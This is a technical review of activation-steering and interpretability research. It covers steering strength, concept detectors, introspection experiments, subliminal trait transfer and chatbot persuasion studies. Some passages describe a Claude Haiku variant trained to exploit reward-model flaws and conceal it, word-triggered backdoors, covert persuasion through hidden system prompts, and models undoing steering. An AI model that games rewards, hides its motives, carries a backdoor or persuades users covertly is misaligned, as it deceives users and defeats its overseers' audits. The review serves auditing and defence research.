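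Training can pass a trait from one model to another through data unrelated to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. For example, a "teacher" model that is fond of owls writes data that have nothing to do with owls, and a "student" model fine-tuned on the data becomes fond of owls too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026) offers an explanation. In two open models, the instruction that gave the teacher its trait had nearly the same effect as adding a single steering vector. That vector slightly changed everything the teacher wrote, including text unrelated to the trait. When the student learned to imitate the text, it acquired a vector pointing in a similar direction, and with it the trait.

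This explains several puzzling facts about subliminal learning. Only some traits pass from teacher to student, because a single vector reproduces some instructions much better than others. Transfer between different models usually fails, because the same slight changes in the text don't correspond to the same vector in another model. The paper doesn't claim to explain every case, and the size of the effect doesn't always match this explanation.

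If a conspiratorial outlook can be passed on in the same way as a fondness for owls, a developer might not find it by searching the training data for conspiracy theories. The experiments give no direct evidence on this, but they suggest that the risk would be greatest when the data come from a steered copy of the model the developer is training.

### Would such claims change people's minds?

A model's false claim may not convince anybody. The best experiments on chatbots and conspiracy theories did not use steering, but they suggest what persuasion requires.

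Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned to remove most of its safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.7 points on average, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as the fine-tuned version in both directions.

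These effects were fairly easy to limit. When told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o raised belief by 4.8 points when arguing for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 11.2 when arguing against one. A correction straight after the conversation left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

Most of the model's individual claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate. It persuaded people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, and it replied to each person's own doubts over as many as ten messages. The steered answers about NASA and the vaccine were blunt falsehoods, and the Gemma continuations about aliens were barely coherent. A steered model could be as persuasive only if steering preserved its ability to argue, and the published demonstrations don't show whether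 it can.

The participants had also agreed to discuss the theory. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a natural chance to persuade. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for ordinary purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

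Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

One reason was that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Even among people who received at least one covert argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing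 to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues delivered the covert arguments through the system prompt, and Costello and colleagues used prompts and fine-tuning. Neither group tested a steered model. A conspiracy vector might reach more people because it acts on every answer, whatever the topic. For the same reason, users would probably notice it, as they noticed the bridge in every answer from Golden Gate Claude. If the vector were weak enough to escape notice, it might produce the kind of brief, occasional remarks that had little effect over eight weeks. An operator would also have less control over the message, because a vector for "conspiracy theorist" doesn't specify a theory, whereas an instruction can name a policy and a side.

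Velez and colleagues point out that a small average effect could still matter in a close election. They also note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. The same method would detect steering too, without access to the model's activations.

### The decision to publish the code

The *Science* team released its code. ScienceBlog reports that the researchers acknowledged the risks and published it so that developers could find and fix weaknesses before others exploited them. MIT News, ScienceBlog and UC San Diego quote no objections to the release. An obvious objection is that ready-made code reduces the skill needed to use a method that is already quick and cheap to run, and nobody can recall the copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

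Publication gives developers only limited help in fixing weaknesses. Users of hosted models can't access the activations, so developers don't need to patch those models against steering by users. Developers of open models can make their next release harder to steer, but someone with the weights can keep the old one or fine-tune the new one. Publication helps more by letting developers use the code to look for unwanted traits before a release and to monitor activations for signs of hallucinated or toxic content. It also lets other researchers check the claims about 512 concepts, which matters because the results depended heavily on the choice of one token.

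The case for secrecy is weaker because little was left to keep secret. Other steering methods were already public, and a plain difference in means, which takes only a few lines of code, did nearly as well on the smallest Llama as the new method with its original settings. Withholding the better method would have hindered a capable attacker only slightly and made the study much harder for outside researchers to check, so on balance the release seems justified. Companies such as Meta had made the more consequential decision earlier, when they published the weights, because outsiders can't steer a model with the code unless they have its weights.

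## Detecting a concept, or a planted one, from inside the model

Developers can also use a concept vector just to detect a concept, by measuring the model's activations along it as the model runs. This could expose concepts that the model's text leaves out, including one that somebody else has inserted. It works best when the developer already knows which concept to look for.

### Combining the layers into one detector

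In the early version of their *Science* paper, Beaglehole and colleagues built detectors for hallucinated, toxic, harmful and untruthful text. They ran each text through a model and took the activation at its last token in every layer. An RFM trained on each layer's activations supplied one or more concept vectors, and projecting the activation onto each vector gave a single number. A second predictor learned from labelled examples how to weigh these numbers to classify the text. With three vectors for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, it would use 96 numbers instead of the about 131,000 in the full activations.

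The table gives the accuracy of several detectors on two hallucination tests. In HaluEval, the detector has to detect whether an answer to a question is made up, and in FAVA, whether a passage contains at least one invented claim. The detectors read activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The last two rows are for models that received only the text and a question about it.

| Method | HaluEval | FAVA |
|---|---|---|
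| RFM at every layer, combined by another RFM | 93.8% | 68.4% |
| Logistic regression at every layer, combined | 93.5% | 61.4% |
| Linear regression at every layer, combined | 92.9% | 66.1% |
| RFM, best single layer | 91.6% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression, best single layer | 92.8% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 60.0% | 54.3% |

On HaluEval, the full method beat GPT-4o by 28.6 percentage points, but an ordinary logistic probe on one layer beat GPT-4o by 27.6 points. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from training a detector on activations rather than from the RFM or from combining layers. On FAVA, the RFM made more difference, but its lead over GPT-4o was only 1.5 points, well within the error margins of three to four points.

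The large gap on HaluEval is also not quite a fair measure of what activations contain. The detectors learned from thousands of labelled HaluEval examples, whereas GPT-4o and Llama had only a prompt. A trained detector can pick up anything that sets the benchmark's false answers apart, including their style. When the researchers applied the directions learned from questions and answers to a more general set of responses, the best detector scored 84.6%. Llama scored 76.8% when asked directly, so the advantage over asking shrank from 34 points to 8.

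GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so these results are weak evidence about whether a detector would beat a judge model from late 2026. A detector will still need less computation than a judge, because it performs only a few calculations on activations the model has already produced.

### A good detector can be a bad steering vector

A perfect steering vector can be a poor detector. In the earlier translation example, English sentences lay at (*x*, 0) and Chinese ones at (*x* + 3, 1), for *x* from 0 to 10. The direction (0, 1) separated the languages but could not translate. Adding (3, 1) does translate English into Chinese, but along that direction English sentences score between 0 and 30 and Chinese ones between 10 and 40, so a sentence that scores 20 could be in either language.

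Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate the same situation with two long ellipses lying side by side. A straight line separates them easily, but moving one onto the other requires a shift mostly along their length. The drawing shows that the direction separating the ellipses can differ from the direction of the shift, but it isn't evidence that they usually differ.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses a model's neurons both to detect concepts and to steer the model. A neuron is a small unit inside a layer that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. It is in effect a built-in steering vector whose strength depends on the context. Neurons chosen for a concept steered about as well as trained vectors, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.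 An auditor who has a detector with 94% accuracy should therefore still test whether it steers, and should not dismiss a good steering vector because it detects poorly.

### Can a model tell that someone inserted a concept?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models could report on their own activations, in experiments that first appeared in late 2025. In the method, called concept injection, the researcher uses ordinary steering to add a vector for a concept such as "bread" while the model reads a prompt that never mentions bread. The prompt explains that researchers can insert thoughts into a model, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.

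*LLMs show a "highly unreliable" capacity to describe their own internal processes* reports that the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, named the right concept about 20% of the time. Opus 4.1 succeeded 42% of the time when asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. The effect disappeared if the researcher added the vector at too early or too late a layer. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below the 20% success rate. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

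Naming the concept is weaker evidence of introspection, since a model steered towards bread tends to write about bread anyway. The claim of introspection depends on the model saying "yes" when asked whether it detects a concept, and steering might make it say yes for other reasons. Trials without an injection can't rule this out, because the model isn't being steered in them. A better control is to inject the concept and ask an unrelated yes-or-no question. *Introspection or entropy?* compares how often models answer yes to the two kinds of question, and argues that current open models do not show introspection by this standard.

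Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a stricter experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They added the vector only while the model processed a first exchange, then removed it and asked in a second message whether someone had injected a concept. They fixed the wording of the first exchange in advance and used it in every trial, so the model couldn't infer the injection from odd things it had written. Any trace of the vector had to be in the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens so that its attention can use them later.

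With a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then put a document before the question that explained how information passes from earlier tokens to later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

Some of their controls support the idea that the model was detecting the injection. Answers to questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, moved by less than 0.2 points. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers also gave the model a list of the nine concepts they used and asked which one they had injected, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Under the best prompt, activations near the end of the network pointed to the right concept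 99.9% of the time when it was "programming" and 89% of the time when it was "death", but never when it was "cats" or "bread".

Other controls are less reassuring. Injection moved the answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under several of the prompts, it moved these answers more than the answers about injection. The model also did about as well when the prompt wrongly claimed that researchers had fine-tuned its parameters, so its answers do not seem to distinguish between the two kinds of change.

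The explanation of introspection may not have caused the improvement, either. When the prompt asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text (chance is 50%). For Llama 3.3 70B, adding the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A prompt that brings out the ability in one model can therefore hide it in another, so a negative result with a single prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

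Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer directly into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" rose close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Someone reading the activations at layer 60 could have detected the injection even when the model went on to deny it.

### Other explanations for the answers

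Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set out two conditions for a convincing test of introspection. The task must require access to the model's internal state, so that nobody could work out the answer from the input alone. The model must also represent that state as an internal state, not just be affected by it. When they re-examined the tampering-detection task, models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a manipulated input. The models may therefore be sensitive to anything unusual without being able to tell its cause.

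That would still be useful for detecting steering, but it falls well short of knowing that somebody inserted the idea of bread. The Qwen experiment shows that information about the particular concept remains in the stored results, but not that the model treats this information as a fact about itself. The researchers explicitly do not claim this stronger kind of self-monitoring.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". Chat models learn to deny having mental states, for example, and these denials affect how often they give the right answer. Shiller also tested other explanations and found that they could account for much of what looks like introspection. The strongest candidates for real introspection are closed models that outsiders cannot steer, so Shiller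 thinks it is up to the companies to show that their models are different.

Lindsey's 20% detection rate seems unlikely to be chance, but the explanations for the results in open models may well apply to Claude too.

### Correcting an answer while being steered

Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupts its own off-topic answers when it is steered, even though nobody has asked it to look for steering. In an example from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, the model was asked how to calculate probability while it was steered towards a feature for body positions. It recommended standing with feet together and counting each "zap", then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a sensible explanation, although the steering was still on.

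Such recoveries happened in 3.8% of the steered trials, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. None of the models corrected itself in 7,892 trials without steering. Telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised the share of answers with another attempt from 7.4% to 31.7%.

The researchers identified 26 sparse autoencoder features that are more active when an answer doesn't match its question. Zeroing all 26 reduced the number of new attempts by 25%, while zeroing random features that were active equally often did not reduce it. The 26 features therefore contribute to the behaviour, but most of it remained without them.

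Self-correction doesn't require introspection. By the time the model interrupts itself, the nonsense about body positions is already in its context, and any competent reader could see that it doesn't answer the question. Under Singh and colleagues' first condition, the self-correction wouldn't count as evidence of access to an internal state.

If models learned to undo steering that developers use to prevent harm, that could still matter for safety. The experiments steered towards harmless, irrelevant topics and did not test whether the model also resists being steered towards harmful content. The researchers also don't know which stage of training produces the behaviour, or whether an attacker could choose a vector that avoids the 26 features. A vector that made every answer slightly more flattering would not take the model off topic, so this mechanism might never react to it.

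### Turning activations into sentences

An outside auditor often doesn't know which concept to build a detector for. The auditor can start by reading what the model writes, but Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so Anthropic's interpretability team considers it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

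In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to translate activations into English. It uses two altered copies of the model under study. One copy, *V*, receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The other, *R*, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of

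‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the activation has to pass through a few paragraphs of text instead of a short list of features.

The formula does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, because some early runs without this step produced garbled text that *R* could still decode. After full training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the two copies were probably not using a private code.

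The descriptions contain some invented details, such as the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. The general themes were right more often than the details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Unlike claims about the input, claims about what the model suspects can't be checked against the text, so the researchers tested them by steering Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea that it was undergoing a test. On all six sets of tasks, the descriptions mentioned testing more often when the model was steered towards the idea and less often when it was steered away, even on tasks where the model never wrote about being tested.

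Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests the tool on behaviour that came from training. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these flaws, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI investigator without access to the training data had to discover the motive behind these habits. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it.

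This is an improvement on a hard task, but at least 85% of the investigations still failed. The tool helped the investigator connect the habits to their common cause, but not find many more of them. The choice of layer also mattered, as it did for the 512 concepts. When the tool was trained on a later layer, its output often mentioned individual habits but not the motive. The tool also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads.

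### Writing text that activates a direction

In November 2026, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write examples instead of descriptions. It receives a direction *v* and writes a short text *x*. The researchers run that text through an unaltered copy of the original model, here Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and calculate

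*s*(*v*, *x*) = maxₜ cos(*v*, *h*ₜ(*x*))

Here *h*ₜ(*x*) is the activation at token *t*. Its cosine with *v* is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is the highest cosine at any token, and training rewards the writer for high scores. Anyone can check an example by running the original model on it, which isn't possible with a description. But a reader may still draw the wrong conclusion from a high-scoring example.

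In the main test, the researchers computed difference-in-means steering vectors for 334 concepts and gave each to the writer, which had never trained on such vectors. A judge model then read eight of the writer's texts and chose the concept from a list of ten. It was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% for natural language autoencoders and 61.4% for the best matches in a 10-million-token collection of web text. On vectors for 119 persona behaviours, the writer scored 83.7% and the autoencoders 85.7%. The differences between the writer and the autoencoders are too small to rank them.

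These scores come from an easier task than an auditor usually faces. The researchers supplied the right direction and gave the judge a list that contained the right concept. In practice, an auditor has to find a suspicious direction and then name its concept without a list to choose from.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tried 48 backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. In one, a mention of Norway made the model produce words such as "rage, hate, destroy". Each backdoor came from a very small fine-tuning update that reads from an input direction and writes to an output direction. For the 32 backdoors with ordinary trigger words, 85% of the texts generated from the output direction contained a word from the hidden response. For the 16 triggered by three-digit codes, 21% did, and none of the texts generated from the input direction contained the code.

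This is better evidence about trained-in behaviour than the steering vectors provide, but the backdoors were unusually well suited to the method. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model in many directions at once, so an auditor would not have a single direction to give the tool. The method also failed to activate 6.5% of a sample of sparse autoencoder features, even with 64 attempts at each, and it failed more often on features that respond to position, such as those for lists and tables.

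### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and the original can look for what changed. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in the two versions. Because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, they can interpret the neuron from the texts that activate it and the words its vector promotes. This requires no additional training or labelled examples.

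Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that what a neuron adds is clearer than what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

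The tests used models with trained-in behaviour, including backdoors, emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, and traits passed on through subliminal learning. Comparing the fine-tuned models with their originals helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and it suggested that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing neurons. If so, an auditor can interpret many of the changes from what the same neurons did in the original model. The method is limited by its need for the original model, which companies often don't publish for their commercial models.

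Shone and Dunlap applied the same approach to public models that had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, so a low score on a cybersecurity test was poor evidence that a model had lost it.

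## How strong the push should be

Anyone who steers a model has to choose a strength, and the experiments described so far used values from 0.05 to 120:

| Case | What the strength multiplies | Strengths that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A vector scaled to the typical size of an activation | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| 512 concepts, Llama 3.1 8B | A vector of length one at each of 31 layers | 0.55 to 0.8 |
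| Insecure code, Qwen3.5-27B | The average difference between two models' activations, at four layers | 3 |
| Bias features, Claude 3 Sonnet | One SAE feature | Up to 5 |
| Eiffel Tower, Llama 3.1 8B | One SAE feature's direction, at one layer | About 8.5 |
| Golden Gate Bridge, Claude 3 Sonnet | The feature's highest recorded level | 10 |
| Conspiracy theories, Gemma 2 9B | A vector aimed at several SAE features | 120 |

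Researchers mostly find these values by trial and error. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), the early version of the *Science* paper, tested six strengths from 0.3 to 0.8 in its Isaac and Cam Newton experiment, applying each both to all layers and to all but the last five.

### Why the raw numbers cannot be compared

A strength means little unless we know the length of the vector it multiplies. In the three-number example, adding (0.6, 0, 0.8) at a strength of 5 is the same as adding (3, 0, 4) at a strength of 1.

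The right strength also depends on the size of the activation, which varies considerably between layers and model families (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*). The same push could be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the typical size is roughly the layer number, a push of length 5 is as large as the activation itself at layer 5 but only a sixth as large at layer 30. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) lists the strength ranges recommended for one steering method on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from 3–4 for Mistral 7B to 20–23 for Falcon 7B.

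The total push also depends on how many layers are steered. At a strength of 0.7, the *Science* team's 31 pushes would add up to about 22 if all the vectors pointed the same way, but only about 3.9 if they were all at right angles to one another. For a clamped feature, the strength setting is the feature's target level, not the size of a push.

Some methods change the activation without adding a vector, for instance by rotating it by an angle. Xenos and colleagues note that settings like this angle have no direct equivalent in ordinary steering. Some settings also don't work gradually. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method that multiplies some of the numbers used in attention. As the multiplier rose, the effect reached its maximum almost at once, so the multiplier worked like an on/off switch. Changing the number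 of steered layers gave much smoother control.

### Strength as a share of the activation

Xenos and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring strength relative to the activation:

*h* + α‖*h*‖*v*

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of the activation and *v* has length one, so α = 0.5 always means a push half as long as the activation. For example, the activation (1, 1, 1) has length 1.73, so steering it along *v* = (0.6, 0, 0.8) with α = 0.5 adds (0.52, 0, 0.69).

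On this scale, some of the cases look much more alike. The Eiffel Tower push of 8.5 was about 57% of a typical activation at layer 15. The *Science* team's strength of 0.7 on the same model was only about 5% of the activation at that layer, but its pushes accumulate across layers. If all the vectors pointed the same way, the total push would be about 0.7 times the layer number, or around 70% of the typical activation at any depth. The true figure is probably lower, since the vectors differ between layers and later layers can remove part of the earlier pushes.

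Relative strength makes the sizes of pushes comparable, but equal pushes can have very different effects on the text, depending on the vector and what the later layers do with it.

### A theory of steering strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Magamed Taimeskhanov, Samuel Vaiter and Damien Garreau derive what should happen to a model's word probabilities as the strength increases. Their theory covers difference-in-means vectors and relies on strong simplifications:

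- Every word belongs to exactly one concept, and each piece of context contains words from only one concept.
- A word is more likely when the context belongs to the same concept. Its probability depends on nothing else about the context.
- The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.
- The model has one activation per context and converts it directly into word scores, with no further layers in between.

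The researchers acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words. The simplifications do lead to a short formula, though. If a word's probability without steering is *p*, its probability with steering is proportional to

*p* · exp(α*M*)

where *M* is the average logarithm of the word's probability in the texts with the concept, minus the same average in the texts without it. A word that is typically 7.4 times as likely in the texts with the concept has an *M* of 2, because e² is about 7.4. Under the assumptions above, *M* is positive for every word that belongs to the concept and zero or negative for every other word.

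Suppose we steer a model towards evil and it can choose among only three words. "Deadly" has a probability of 0.05 and an *M* of 2, "bad" has 0.15 and 1, and "nice" has 0.80 and −1. At a strength of 1, the three products are 0.05 × e² = 0.369, 0.15 × e = 0.408 and 0.80 × e⁻¹ = 0.294. Dividing each by their sum, 1.071, gives the new probabilities. The table repeats this for other strengths:

| Strength | "deadly" | "bad" | "nice" | Both evil words | Added prediction error |
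|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.345 | 0.381 | 0.275 | 0.725 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.281 | 0.027 | 0.973 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 0.869 | 0.130 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 4.80 |

Although "bad" belongs to the concept, its probability rises and then falls as the strength increases. A word gains probability only while its *M* is above the average *M* of all the words, weighted by their current probabilities. That average starts at −0.55 and rises with the strength, as the evil words become more likely. At a strength of about 1.16, it passes 1, which is the *M* of "bad", and the probability of "bad" peaks at 39%. Above that strength, "bad" loses probability to "deadly".

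The theory predicts this rise and fall for every word except those with the highest or lowest *M*. In this example, even a rare word unrelated to evil, with an *M* of 0, would become more likely until the strength reached about 0.47, and then less likely. Words outside the concept always peak before words within it, so there should be a useful range of strengths where unrelated words are already fading but several concept words are still likely.

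### Whole concepts, prediction errors and extreme strengths

The probability of the concept as a whole never falls as the strength increases. In the table, the two evil words together go from 0.028 to 0.998 along an S-shaped curve. If *F* is their combined probability, it grows at a rate of

*F*(1 − *F*) × (average *M* within the concept − average *M* outside it)

The first part is small when *F* is near 0 or 1 and largest at one half, so the curve is steepest in the middle. At a strength of zero, the averages are 1.25 and −1, and the rate is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2.25 = 0.36.

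If any other concept contains neither a highest-*M* nor a lowest-*M* word, its probability eventually falls to zero, whether the strength goes far up or far down. According to the paper's verbal summary, such concepts return to their unsteered probability, but its formula and proof give zero. In an earlier theory, Kiho Park and colleagues predicted that other concepts would keep the same probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this can seem true in experiments because researchers usually count how often a concept appears in sampled text. A word's probability could fall from one in ten thousand to one in a million without changing that count. The count can also miss increases, so a concept may become steadily more likely well before it first appears in an answer.

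Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers measure this by cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over the words that actually come next. For small strengths, the increase is approximately

½ × (variance of *M*) × α²

with the variance averaged over contexts. For the three words above, the variance is 0.85. A strength of 0.1 therefore adds about 0.004 to the error and a strength of 0.2 adds about 0.017, four times as much. There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model is already at the lowest possible error, where the curve is flat. Small pushes therefore cost very little. The formula holds only near zero, and at a strength of 1 it gives 0.42 where the exact increase is 0.62.

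The prediction for extreme strengths applies to real transformers, the kind of network these language models are built on. Each layer rescales the activation to a standard size before using it. Suppose we steer two different activations, (1, 1, 1) and (−2, 3, 0), along (0.6, 0, 0.8) at a strength of 100. They become (61, 1, 81) and (58, 3, 80). Rescaled to length one, they are about (0.60, 0.01, 0.80) and (0.59, 0.03, 0.81), almost the same. Later layers can't undo this, because their inputs are rescaled too, which limits how much they can add. As the strength grows, the model's word probabilities depend less and less on the prompt, until only the steering vector matters.

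### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on 11 models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters. These were a small one-layer network of their own and models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They steered the models towards 12 concepts, including joy, lying, mathematics and sycophancy.

The rise and fall of individual words appeared across models and concepts. At very high strengths, a few words dominated. When the researchers steered a middle or late layer, these words usually suited the concept, such as "despair" for depression and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. The dominant words were generally the ones with the highest *M*, as predicted, when the researchers steered the last layer, but generally not when they steered earlier layers.

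Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text also changed as predicted. It rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at high strengths, where the output no longer depended on the prompt.

The S-curve prediction did less well, and the researchers call it "more often true than false". To test it, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at each strength and had a judge model decide whether the concept was present. The prediction failed most often when they steered early layers, and the curves were less clean for difficult concepts such as lying than for joy. Sometimes the most likely token became a dash or a full stop, and the concept disappeared from the text. Something similar happened in the Eiffel Tower experiment at high strengths.

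When the researchers steered a small Gemma model towards evil, the measured amount of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise was an error, because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of that rise. The judge also accepted any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a high point on the S-curve doesn't mean the answer was good.

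### Choosing a value in two steps

The researchers turn the theory into a procedure:

1. Find the highest strength at which the output is still healthy. Signs of trouble are that a few tokens take nearly all the probability, or that different prompts lead to the same output.
2. Below that limit, choose the strength that makes the concept most common while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed budget, such as a maximum increase in cross-entropy.

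This still involves trying different values, but it narrows the range and makes the trade-off explicit. With a budget of 0.7 in the three-word example, the best whole-number strength is 1, which raises the evil words from 20% to 73%. A strength of 2 would add another 25 percentage points but quadruple the errors.

Other researchers set the budget differently. Xenos and colleagues had a judge model rate answers for fluency and for keeping to the task. In their tests of emotions and personality traits, they chose the strength with the largest effect among those that kept both ratings above 85%. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) applies a budget at every token. It tries a short list of strengths and uses the highest one that keeps the difference between the model's word probabilities with and without steering below a threshold.

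When choosing a strength, developers should measure quality on the kind of text the model will write. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, moderate strengths improved some methods' results on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, but higher strengths could hurt performance on UltraFeedback, a set of general requests. A strength chosen on TruthfulQA alone could therefore make the model worse at other requests.

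A stronger push amplifies everything in the vector, including anything that got there by accident, so a better vector also allows more of the concept within the same budget. Xenos and colleagues showed this by drawing about 90% of their example texts from one group of topics. The difference in means then pointed mostly towards the topic, and its score on AxBench, the steering benchmark, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Their own method, which removes directions along which other concepts also vary, scored 0.543 on the same texts. In their emotion tests on Qwen3-8B, with the 85% limits in place, their method scored 80 out of 100 for the intended emotion, compared with 62 for difference in means and 66 for prompting.

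### Letting the strength change from token to token

Any single strength is a compromise because the theory predicts that the best strength depends on the context. Hsu and colleagues note that nearly all existing methods use one fixed strength, and UC San Diego lists adapting the *Science* team's method to specific inputs as a next step. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), an instruction in the prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, so pushing equally at every token imitates it poorly.

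Many adaptive rules measure how much of the concept is already present and add what is missing. Herbster and colleagues compare two of them. One moves every activation that scores below a boundary up to a target score, much like the capping used on the Assistant Axis. The other also changes only activations below the boundary, but adds 2α times their distance to it. If the boundary is 3 and α is 1, an activation that scores 1 moves to 5, one that scores 2.9 moves to 3.1, and one that scores 4 stays at 4.

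*RAPTOR* (2026) sets the strength at each layer so that a probe assigns a 99.99% probability to the concept being present, or to its being absent. The median strength needed was between about 4 and 12, depending on the task, but the highest was 249. The probe reached its target almost every time, but this is a weak test of steering because a push, especially one as strong as 249, can change the probe's output without having the intended effect on the text.

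*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It allows a larger change where the activation already points along the concept's direction or opposite to it, and a smaller one where the activation is unrelated, to avoid disturbing text that has nothing to do with the concept. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected numbers in the activation instead of adding to them, so large numbers change more than small ones. Which approach is better probably depends on the aim. A developer correcting dishonesty wants the largest push where honesty is most lacking, but to make a model more cheerful where cheerfulness is appropriate, it makes sense to push hardest where some cheerfulness is already present.

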